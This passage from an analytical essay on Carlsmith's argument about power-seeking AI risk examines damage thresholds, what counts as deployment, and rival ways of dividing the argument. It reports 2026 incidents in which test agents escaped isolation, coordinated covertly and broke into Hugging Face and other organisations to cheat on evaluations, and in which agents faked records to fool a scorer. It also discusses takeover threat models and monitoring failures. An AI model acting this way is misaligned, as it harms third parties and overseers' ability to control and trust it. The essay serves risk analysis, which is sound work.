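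The question could avoid that problem by asking whether a catastrophe happens within 20 years of APS systems becoming feasible. In the earlier example, the answer would then be 11.3 percent for every arrival date. The arrival date might still affect the actual risk, because later systems could benefit from more safety research or appear in a more cautious world. Readers who wanted to know the risk in their own lifetime would also need a forecast of when the systems will arrive. And forecasters would have to agree on when the 20 years begin. On the loose reading of Carlsmith's definition, the period may have begun by 2026, while on the strict reading its start could still be decades away.

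## How much harm counts as high-impact

Carlsmith could have chosen a threshold other than a trillion dollars of damage for High-Impact Failures, just as he could have chosen a year other than 2070. A failure that people manage to stop counts against that premise if they stop it before it reaches the threshold, and against Disempowerment if they stop it later.

Carlsmith compares his trillion-dollar threshold with the costs of three disasters. He lists Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion, both in 2021 dollars, and Covid-19 at about $16 trillion for the United States alone. He describes the threshold as about six Katrinas. His Katrina figure looks slightly low, since the US government put the damage at $125 billion at the time, or about $173 billion in 2021 dollars, but a trillion dollars is still just under six Katrinas. Chernobyl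 falls nearly a quarter short of the threshold, and Covid-19 cost about 16 times the threshold.

These figures measure different things. Katrina's is mostly property damage, while estimates for Chernobyl as high as this one add up about thirty years of costs. The Covid-19 figure comes from the economists Cutler and Summers, and more than half of it is the dollar value they assigned to deaths and ill health, with each death counted as a $7 million loss. At that value, an AI attack that killed 143,000 people would pass Carlsmith's threshold without destroying any property. He doesn't say how to count the damage, and a reader who counts only property damage would give High-Impact Failures a lower credence than one who also counts deaths.

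It is also unclear whether the cost of stopping an AI system counts as damage. Carlsmith mentions a system with so many copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. Either would probably cost trillions of dollars. If that cost counts, High-Impact Failures could be true because people successfully stopped the system.

### Raising and lowering the bar

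Changing the threshold for high-impact harm doesn't change the joint probability of the two premises, as long as every takeover meets the threshold. The table below shows this for several thresholds. The second row uses Carlsmith's credences, and the other rows use invented figures.

| Bar for High-Impact Failures | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 90% | 29% | 26% |
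| $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| $5 trillion | 50% | 52% | 26% |
| So high that only takeovers pass | 26% | 100% | 26% |

The last row is equivalent to merging the two premises into one. Carlsmith's three-premise version does this too, and doesn't mention damage at all.

The exception is a quiet takeover that does too little damage to count as high-impact. Carlsmith told Soares that basically any story of an AI catastrophe implies a trillion dollars of damage, but parts of his report suggest otherwise. He writes that a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Developers might also train a system out of directly harming people without removing its other ways of seeking power.

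Damage measures the harm people suffer, which can differ greatly from the power an AI system gains. Suppose AI systems earn $2 trillion by selling software and quietly use the money to buy factories and political influence. Their customers got what they paid for, so there may be no damage to measure until people discover they have lost control. If a system instead copies itself onto millions of computers, and the owners spend $1.5 trillion replacing them, it passes the damage threshold but ends up with no power.

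Permanently losing control of the future could arguably count as a loss of far more than a trillion dollars. Every takeover would then meet the threshold by definition, and nothing in Carlsmith's wording requires the damage to come first. But many readers will imagine a huge disaster followed by a takeover. If they leave out takeovers without such a disaster, their total will be too low. Lowering the threshold to a billion dollars wouldn't bring those cases back in if they do no measurable damage. A threshold based on the power or resources that systems gain in unintended ways would include them.

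### Whether large failures can be corrected

The trillion-dollar threshold is most useful if people can still correct some of the failures that pass it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares expects such failures to be rare because he thinks small improvements in the quality of a system's thinking will produce sudden jumps in what it can do, so AI development might pass through the dangerous but correctable range in a weekend. For example, getting 90 percent of the way to a working design for microscopic machines doesn't produce machines with 90 percent of the effect. He also says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

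Raising the threshold somewhat wouldn't affect this argument. Soares remarks that a trillion dollars isn't such a huge sum these days and offers to use ten trillion instead. He assigns 95 percent to Disempowerment both because he thinks the range is narrow and because he expects society to waste any warning it gets.

Carlsmith answered that technologies often improve gradually, even those that seem either to work or not. The first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. He found the comparison between engineers and six-year-olds more convincing. But he thought it was harder to explain how an AI system could overpower everyone without nanotechnology, biological weapons or unlimited hacking ability. A system without these might do a great deal of damage but still be defeated.

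The range could be narrow even if AI improves gradually. Carlsmith notes in his report that the understanding that lets a system see the benefits of power may be closely related to the understanding that helps it avoid getting caught. If the two develop together, systems may spend little or no time seeking power openly and failing, so people would see few correctable failures of any size.

In his answers to Open Philanthropy's form, Aschenbrenner wrote that if AI started causing damage on the scale of climate change, people would very likely be able to stop it from taking over the world. He thought other AI systems could defend against hacking and fight the rogue system, and governments could cut off its computing power by having the US Navy intercept chip shipments or by firing missiles at data centers. He also thought a frightening failure might lead to a moratorium, during which researchers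 could use narrower AI systems to work on alignment.

Carlsmith doubted that controlling computing power would be so easy. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so an existing system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's supply. It could also hide its computers, or persuade people to give it access to more. Much like Soares, he argued that a failed takeover would lead to a moratorium only if it were scary enough to make the world halt a profitable industry, and he thought few systems would be capable of that without also being capable of succeeding.

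He also accused Aschenbrenner of assuming that people would correct every power grab short of a world takeover. An AI system that escapes onto the internet and quietly makes money might instead become one of many problems that the world lives with. Carlsmith counts the damage from all misaligned systems together toward the damage bar, so fifty failures a year costing $1 billion each would add up to a trillion dollars in twenty years without any single disaster. Soares's argument about what one system can do doesn't rule this out. But gradual losses might frighten governments less than one trillion-dollar disaster would.

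The superforecasters' final median of 5 percent for Disempowerment suggests that people would regain control after about 95 percent of trillion-dollar failures. The median doesn't show whether the forecasters expected people to respond well or AI systems to be too weak to win. A commenter on Carlsmith's summary of the results identified High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment as the main disagreement and wanted to know the forecasters' reasons.

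Even if Soares is right about the narrow range, Carlsmith's total wouldn't necessarily rise. Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's credences imply a 26 percent chance of disempowerment and a 39 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure that falls short of it. Suppose he concluded that half of those 39 percentage points depended on a range of capability that hardly exists. If the systems would be stronger than he had thought, those failures would become takeovers. Disempowerment would rise to 70 percent, and the total would rise from 5.1 to 9 percent. If the systems would be weaker, their failures would stay below a trillion dollars. High-Impact Failures would then fall to 45.5 percent and Disempowerment would rise to 57 percent, leaving the total at 5.1 percent. When Carlsmith considered revising Disempowerment in response to Soares, he didn't say whether he would also revise High-Impact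 Failures.

### What remains after merging the two premises

If the first three premises are true, each person's credences in High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment give probabilities for three possible outcomes. The table shows these as rounded percentages, using Soares's off-the-cuff figures for the six premises and the superforecasters' final medians.

| Forecaster | No trillion-dollar failure | Trillion-dollar failure without disempowerment | Disempowerment |
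| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 5% | 86% |
| Lifland | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| Wallace | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Nanda | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Tarsney | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Superforecasters | 75% | 24% | 1% |
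| Thorstad | 70% | 30% | 0.2% |

Merging the premises would combine the two middle columns, leaving only the last column separate. The figures in that last column run from 9 to 90 percent even without Thorstad, but they would all be the same if the reviewers disagreed only about what counts as a trillion dollars of damage. For the ten remaining reviewers, the typical spread is a factor of about 2.0 for High-Impact Failures, 1.7 for Disempowerment and 2.4 for the merged premise. The last figure is almost exactly what one would expect if their answers to the two premises were unrelated. Merging removes the problem of defining damage, but the reviewers still disagree about how likely people are to lose control.

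The merged figure also hides why people disagree. Soares and Anonymous 1 both give very little probability to a trillion-dollar failure in which people survive and keep their power. But Soares expects takeover, while Anonymous 1 expects people to prevent large failures. Aschenbrenner's merged figure is close to Anonymous 1's, but he thinks a huge but correctable failure is more likely than not. A government that agreed with Aschenbrenner would prepare to contain a disaster, while one that agreed with Anonymous 1 would focus on learning from small incidents.

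### Thresholds in law and company policy

Lawmakers and AI companies have set thresholds for serious harm, all lower than Carlsmith's. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic risks", and New York's RAISE Act covers similar risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" to help the company decide which capabilities to track.

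| Source | Financial bar | Human bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| New York's RAISE Act, as lawmakers passed it in June 2025 | At least $1 billion of damages | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured |
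| Carlsmith's High-Impact Failures | More than $1 trillion of damage | None stated |

New York has since amended its act to bring it close to California's. In all three rules, meeting either threshold is enough. At Cutler and Summers's value of $7 million per life, 50 deaths would be a loss of $350 million, so deaths would meet California's definition at a much lower dollar value than property damage would.

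The financial threshold in California's SB 53 is a thousandth of Carlsmith's, and the two also count different events. SB 53 counts the harm from a single incident, while Carlsmith adds up the damage from all misaligned systems. The law includes AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which need not involve misaligned power-seeking. It also covers serious crimes and cyberattacks that AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and AI that evades the control of its developer or user, which is the category closest to Carlsmith's argument. A developer has to consider these risks before any harm happens, whereas High-Impact Failures is true only if the damage occurs.

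Using a billion-dollar bar in Carlsmith's High-Impact Failures premise would raise the credence in it, perhaps to the 90 percent in the earlier table. But passing the bar would then be a weaker warning. If every takeover passes the bar, learning that the premise is true should divide a person's probability of disempowerment by their credence in the premise. With the trillion-dollar bar, Carlsmith's probability would rise from 26 to 40 percent, and that of someone who accepted the superforecasters' medians would rise from about 1 to 5 percent. With a billion-dollar bar and a credence of 90 percent, Carlsmith's would rise only from 26 to 29 percent, and the other person's would barely change. People would probably get the warning earlier with the lower bar, though, when they had more time to act on it.

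A billion-dollar loss is also more likely to have an ordinary explanation. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and cost large American companies about $5.4 billion, according to the insurer Parametrix. That loss involved no AI system seeking power, so investigators would need to know how an AI system behaved, as well as how much damage it did, before treating a loss of that size as a warning about takeover.

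In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, skeptics counted whether AI would demonstrate harmful power-seeking among the questions most important to their forecasts. The hacking incidents of 2026 could therefore persuade some skeptics, even though the damage was far below a trillion dollars.

A lack of further incidents after several small failures would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that developers had made their systems safer or that the systems had become better at hiding their behavior. Carlsmith warns that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people will detect. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch.

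## What counts as deployment: laws and the incidents of 2026

The hacking incidents of 2026 might persuade some skeptics that AI systems seek power, but they may not count toward the High-Impact Failures premise. That premise is about deployed APS systems, and the best-documented incident involved AI agents that OpenAI was still testing.

Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the move from testing to real-world influence, and one of his examples of gradual deployment is the language model GPT-3. OpenAI first opened it to a few people, then offered it through a limited service that the company still controlled. Training and deployment are even harder to separate when a system keeps learning while people use it.

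"Deployment" has at least three possible definitions. A narrow definition covers only the release of a system to outside users. A middle definition adds internal use, such as a company using an unreleased model to write its own code. A broad definition covers any real-world influence, even if the system gains it by breaking out of a training run or a test.

Carlsmith's text leaves open which reading is right. He compares deployment to the point where a product "launches" or "ships", which suggests the narrow reading. But his definition refers to influence rather than customers, and he uses the term "unintentional deployment" for a system that escapes and gains influence without anyone choosing to deploy it, which suggests that an escaped system counts as deployed. His examples of catastrophes that his premises miss include the unintentional deployment of systems that aren't even superficially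 attractive to deploy. He doesn't say how to count the escape of a system that is attractive to deploy.

### What each reading does to the credences

Alignment Difficulty depends on the inputs a system would receive if deployed. A broader reading of deployment counts more inputs, so a system has more chances to fail to be practically PS-aligned. A model that behaves well for customers but attacks other companies' computers during tests could pass on the narrow reading and fail on the broad one. A misaligned system can also more easily look attractive to deploy on the broader reading, because a company might use a model for its own research that it would not dare to sell. Both effects are reasons to give Alignment Difficulty a higher credence on that reading.

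A broader reading of deployment also changes High-Impact Failures, because damage from more systems counts toward the trillion dollars. On the narrow reading, an AI system could escape from a laboratory and take over the world, and the premise would still be false if no released system had done comparable damage.

Suppose a forecaster uses the broad reading and accepts Carlsmith's credences, which give the two premises a joint probability of 26 percent if the argument's first two premises are true. Of those 26 percentage points, 20 are for cases where released systems alone do a trillion dollars of damage. Another 4 are for cases where the damage reaches a trillion only if internal use counts, and the last 2 are for cases where it does so only if training and tests count as well. This split is invented, as are the credences for Alignment Difficulty in the first two rows below.

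| What counts as deployment | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Both | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public release only | 36% | 56% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Release and internal use | 39% | 62% | 24% | 4.7% |
| Any real-world influence | 40% | 65% | 26% | 5.1% |

The forecaster expects the same future in every row. The total is lower on the narrower readings only because they exclude some catastrophes from the argument.

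The gap is only about a percentage point here, but it would be much wider for someone who expects the most dangerous systems to stay inside the companies that build them. A reader could switch definitions between premises without noticing. Multiplying 40 percent from the bottom row by 56 percent from the top row gives 22 percent, which isn't the joint probability on any of the three readings.

### Internal use in law and policy

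California's SB 53 defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. But the law's requirements also cover models that developers use internally. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office.

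The European Union's AI Act defines more than one point of deployment. A company places a system or model "on the market" when it first supplies it commercially in the EU. It puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system to someone for first use or starts using the system itself for the intended purpose. A company's own use can therefore bring an AI system under the act.

By contrast, the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, depend on whether a developer has placed the model on the market. According to the act's introductory notes, a model that a company uses only for internal processes generally doesn't count as being on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, developers of the most capable models the act covers must also address serious risks that arise during development.

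The act exempts research and testing before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. An escape from an isolated test is hard to classify under these rules because the system operates in the real world, but the act describes real-world testing as something people do on purpose to gather data.

A forecaster who applied SB 53's definition of "deploy" to Carlsmith's premises would leave out risks from internal use that the same law requires developers to manage. Those risks are the subject of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues. They worry that companies will use their best models to automate AI research long before releasing them. A misaligned model could use that position to gain power without anyone outside the company knowing. They also worry that a company could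 use rapid internal progress to gain unchecked economic or political power.

Only the first of these concerns belongs to Carlsmith's argument, since people can misuse a perfectly obedient system to gain power. But it would be odd to define deployment in a way that excludes that first concern. Anthropic's employees already report large productivity gains from the company's best internal model, so an unreleased system can considerably influence how a company builds its next one.

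### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had to exploit software weaknesses inside an isolated environment. Some of the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Like other systems of 2026, the agents might count as APS systems on a loose reading of the term but probably not on a strict one.

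About 95 percent of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the other 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI says it did not intend to release the research model and that only a few employees used it, for internal research. On the narrow reading, it was therefore not deployed. OpenAI's first account, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), called what appears to be the same model "pre-release", so a reader could have taken the attack as a preview of how a forthcoming product would behave.

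The answer is less clear on the middle reading. METR set out to learn, among other things, whether the models were in internal use or only being tested. Its published answer doesn't settle this for the research model, and OpenAI removed some details about how it trained and used the model. Even if employees relied on the model for other work, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. They count as deployed on this reading only if using one copy internally means deploying every copy.

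The agents running GPT-5.6 Sol raise the same problem on the narrow reading. If they made up 5 percent of the attackers, there were about 35 of them. OpenAI had released the model, but these copies ran with reduced safeguards and without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Carlsmith's standard of practical PS-alignment suggests treating copies separately, because one copy can meet the standard while another fails it. On that view, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to customers didn't count as deploying the copies in the test.

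### Was it misaligned power-seeking?

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both statements could be true of an agent that was seeking power in Carlsmith's sense, since a system can seek power purely as a means to finishing its task.

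The agents at Hugging Face gained credentials and administrator access in order to pass a test. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about or reaching the program that would score them, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. These counts are approximate, because an AI tool produced them and METR's investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

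OpenAI didn't intend this behavior. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in each target program, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was out of scope. OpenAI calls the behavior misaligned and traces it partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. In one training run, the research model probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. This suggests a problem with the goals the model had learned, since incompetence alone wouldn't explain such a skillful attack.

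Carlsmith's examples of warning shots include systems that break out of contained environments and get unauthorized access to resources. The attack fits that description whichever definition of deployment a reader prefers, even if the agents wanted access for a limited purpose and showed no wish to control people or keep resources permanently. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

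METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which the agents had faked part of the record of their actions to hide what they were doing, though only in small trials. The faking was meant to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign in the agents' reasoning that they were trying to deceive people. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability rather than deception, but lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as a control.

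The harm was far below Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and copied four private code repositories. Even if the attack had cost $100 million, it would take 10,000 like it to reach the threshold. The damage counts toward that total only on the broad reading, not the narrow one. On either reading, the attack is more useful as evidence about future systems than for what it adds to the total.

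### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from isolated environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic disclosed a more serious group of cases in July 2026. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

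These breaches count as deployment on the broad reading, since they had real-world effects. But a mistake in a test's setup makes it harder to tell whether the model was misaligned. If a model mistook a real organization for a simulated target, it was doing what its testers had asked, and the fault lay with the setup. If it realized the target was real and carried on anyway, the case would be much closer to the attack on Hugging Face. Two break-ins that do the same damage could therefore count differently toward High-Impact Failures, depending on whether the model believed its target was real.

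The table shows how the three readings of deployment classify these cases. The last row is an invented case for comparison.

| Case | Public release only | Release and internal use | Any real-world influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's research model at Hugging Face | Not deployed | Unclear | Deployed |
| Test copies of GPT-5.6 Sol at Hugging Face | Deployed only if releasing a model deploys every copy | Deployed only if using a model elsewhere deploys every copy | Deployed |
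| Anthropic's internal model in a misconfigured test | Not deployed | Depends on how else Anthropic used it | Deployed |
| A customer's AI agent that takes over someone else's account | Deployed | Deployed | Deployed |

### Do developers control systems better before release?

The best argument for the narrow reading is that developers have more control over a system before they release it. Carlsmith writes that, other things equal, a system in training or testing is less able to cause harm, so it is better for problems to appear then. Some tests deliberately try to provoke power-seeking for this reason. If he is right, the narrow reading leaves out few disasters on the scale of a trillion dollars. (The broad reading doesn't count every bad test result either, because a system that tries to seize power in a sealed environment has no real-world influence.)

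In July 2026, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It says that research systems often lack the protections it gives its products. In experiments after the attack, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.

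The hundredfold reduction comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. METR didn't test whether the missing filters would have prevented the attack, though it thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A system that attacks 100 times less often still isn't practically PS-aligned, because that standard allows no misaligned power-seeking. If one in ten agents attacked other systems without the protections, one in a thousand would with them, so a million agents on similar tasks would carry out 1,000 attacks. Most customers don't set tasks like these, but a released model runs far more often than one in a test.

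Monitoring was weak too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the cybersecurity test, but the employees on call said the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It fixed the problem and resumed testing two days later, but by July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet.

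The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until July 20. During those days, OpenAI was no better able to stop the agents than it would have been with a released product, which might have had more protection.

But once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could act quickly. It began blocking the test on July 20 and by July 23 had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, although it found one more version on July 29. No outside customers depended on the model, so OpenAI could withdraw it without interrupting their business. Withdrawing a popular product would have been much more costly, and a developer can't recall a model after letting people download it.

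OpenAI was worse at preventing harm before release than you would expect from Carlsmith's argument, but it could stop the system easily once it found the problem. With a more capable system, shutting down the developer's own computers might not be enough, because the system might copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed. The attack is therefore a good reason to include escapes from tests in the argument, but only weak evidence that they account for much of the risk.

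OpenAI has since responded by isolating its test environments more strictly and limiting their internet access. These changes make escapes less likely, which is a reason to lower the credence in High-Impact Failures on the broad reading of deployment. They hardly matter on the narrow reading, because a model that behaves well inside a more secure test environment could still seek power after its release.

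## Other ways of dividing the same argument

Several rival versions of the argument have no premise about deployment, so their readers don't have to decide whether OpenAI had deployed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a reader who expects developers to hold dangerous systems back still has to include that expectation in the probability of another premise, and that premise is different in each version.

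### Versions with different premises

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, set out what they call the "Ur-argument", which also has six premises:

- **Intelligence:** People can build AI systems that have goals and are smarter than humans.
- **Capability:** Such systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals.
- **Power-seeking:** They would face natural pressures to seek power at people's expense, unless safeguards or compatible goals prevented it.
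- **Non-alignment:** By default, they would have neither.
- **Incentive:** People will want to build them despite the risks.
- **Superiority:** Once the systems exist, people will find it extraordinarily difficult to stop them from gaining power.

Incentive comes after Non-alignment, so readers judge it assuming the systems are misaligned. Someone who thinks nobody would want visibly flawed systems therefore has a reason to give Incentive a low credence. In Carlsmith's version, the same view lowers their credence in Alignment Difficulty.

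Levinstein and Rushing also distinguish several meanings of "power". One is control over resources that matter to people, such as money, iron or other people's decisions. Another is robustness, the ability to reach a goal even when circumstances change. If a bus to the airport breaks down, a passenger with money for a taxi has more power in this sense than one without. Levinstein and Rushing expect AI systems with goals to seek robustness, but they don't know whether the systems would seize resources to get it. A reader who takes "power" to mean robustness could give the Power-seeking premise a probability of nearly 100 percent. To be consistent, that reader would have to give a later step a lower probability, because many systems that seek robustness might never threaten anyone.

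Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two arguments. They divide one of these, the Problem of Power-Seeking, into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why this could lead to catastrophe, and why people would develop and deploy such systems anyway. Because the deployment question comes last, readers consider it after already supposing that the systems would be catastrophic. Deception also falls under this question, since people might well release a system that appears safe during development. In his closing section, Carlsmith counts such a system under Alignment Difficulty.

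The other argument, the Singularity Hypothesis, is that human-level AI would soon lead to systems far more capable than any person. This would help explain how AI could gain power, but it isn't necessary. Bales and colleagues point out that many less capable systems might gain power together, or that people might hand power to them. Multiplying by the probability of the Singularity Hypothesis would therefore make the total too low. Bales and colleagues don't multiply probabilities, and they present both arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not that it is very probable.

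*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts takeover before alignment. In its formula, p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, p₂ the probability that it takes over, p₃ the probability that it is misaligned, and p₄ the probability that an aligned system is not corrigible, meaning that it doesn't accept correction:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

In this version, a takeover can end well if the AI is both aligned and corrigible. Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise covers only takeovers that result from misaligned power-seeking.

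The order of the questions can greatly change the answers. Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of being misaligned, and takes over with a probability of 50 percent if it is misaligned and 10 percent if it isn't. Someone who considers alignment first gives misalignment a probability of 40 percent, while someone who first supposes that a takeover has happened gives it 77 percent, because most takeovers come from misaligned systems. The probability of a misaligned takeover is 20 percent either way (0.40 × 0.50, or 0.26 × 0.77, where 0.26 is the overall probability of a takeover).

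Carlsmith also divided the problem in a new way in his 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which sets out conditions that would make it rational for an AI to try to take over the world. The AI has to be able to plan, let its plans guide its behavior, stick to them, and include takeover among the plans it considers. It has to care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. It also has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best harmless alternative.

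Carlsmith treats that last comparison as something like an expected-value calculation. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of success. Let S be the value it places on a successful takeover, after subtracting anything it dislikes doing along the way. F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of the best harmless alternative. The AI tries to take over if:

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

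For example, if S is 100, F is 0 and B is 99, the AI tries only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. If better computer security reduced that chance from 99.5 to 90 percent, the AI would not try. In the six premises, better security is a reason to assign a lower probability to Alignment Difficulty as well as to Disempowerment.

Carlsmith concludes that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that some AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the result depends on details of an AI's motives that these arguments rarely discuss. He calls his 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this. The essay gives no probabilities and has no premise about deployment.

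### Multiplying the ways that survival can fail

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with the ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity could ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

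Each of these is a layer of safety, and humanity survives if any layer holds. The probability of doom is therefore the product of the four layers' chances of failing, each given that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50 percent chance of holding, the probability of doom is 6.25 percent. It rises to about 66 percent if each layer's chance of holding is 10 percent, and falls to one in ten thousand if it is 90 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a pessimist who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance of holding, and report a probability of doom between roughly 24 and 81 percent. The lower figure should be about 32 percent (0.75⁴).

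The table compares where each version of the argument puts the disputed lines.

| Version | Alignment | Deployment | Misbehavior and loss of control | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Alignment Difficulty | Split between Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures | High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment | 5.1% |
| The three stages that Soares answered | Middle stage | Split between the middle and last stages | Last stage, together with catastrophe | 77% |
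| Ur-argument | Non-alignment | No premise, but Incentive covers the wish to build | Power-seeking and Superiority | 25% for threatening power-seeking |
| Problem of Power-Seeking | Part of the reply to an objection | Last question | The other three questions | None |
| Carlsmith's 2024 framework | Spread across goals and incentives | None | Attempted takeover is the conclusion | None |
| Economic formula | After takeover | None | Takeover comes before alignment | None |
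| Survival stories | Third layer | No layer, but a ban on research is a cultural plateau | Oversight | 6.25% if each layer has a 50% chance |

Although *AI Survival Stories* is about survival, it uses the same kind of calculation as Carlsmith's report. A layer that fails corresponds to a premise that is true, and both methods multiply the probabilities of everything that has to happen before a catastrophe. Carlsmith's credences can therefore be converted into layers:

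| Layer | What it means in Carlsmith's argument | Chance that it holds if earlier layers fail | Percentage points of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | Timelines is false | 35% | 35 |
| Cultural plateau | Incentives is false | 20% | 13 |
| Alignment | Alignment Difficulty is false | 60% | 31 |
| Oversight | High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment or Catastrophe is false | 75% | 7, 8 and 0.3 |

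The four chances of failure necessarily multiply to 5.1 percent, but the layers only roughly match the premises. Incentives could be weak without a ban, for example because other AI designs turned out to be more useful. A ban that followed a terrible accident would count against one of Carlsmith's later premises, whereas Cappelen and colleagues would call it a cultural plateau.

The two methods also count different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues define doom as extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. If AI took over the world's governments but let people flourish with a good deal of freedom in their own lives, they would classify that future as a survival story, under alignment. Carlsmith might count it as disempowerment, depending on how many resources people could still direct.

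Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's argument ends in 2070. They warn that even small risks add up over such a long period. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year would make the chance of catastrophe about 5 percent over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, but about 95 percent over 3,000 years. Someone could therefore agree with Carlsmith's total and still be very pessimistic about oversight as Cappelen and colleagues define it.

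In a later reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss an objection from the philosopher Leonard Dung. He regards their method as giving an upper bound on the risk, because their list of survival stories may be incomplete. His main example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which aligned systems restrain misaligned ones. Other methods, such as listing the conditions for catastrophe, may give a lower bound if they leave out some catastrophes.

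Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth story. If it had a 50 percent chance of working after the other four had failed, it would halve a total of 6.25 percent to about 3.1 percent. They could instead define oversight broadly enough to include it, but the chance that oversight holds would then have to rise from 50 to 75 percent to give the same result.

They also accept that their estimate is an upper bound in principle, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons they might not, such as illness, a better party or trouble with a babysitter. Some other reason could keep the friend away, but this is fairly unlikely. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because people have a lot of experience of why friends miss parties and none of surviving extremely powerful AI.

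### Does survival need everything to go right?

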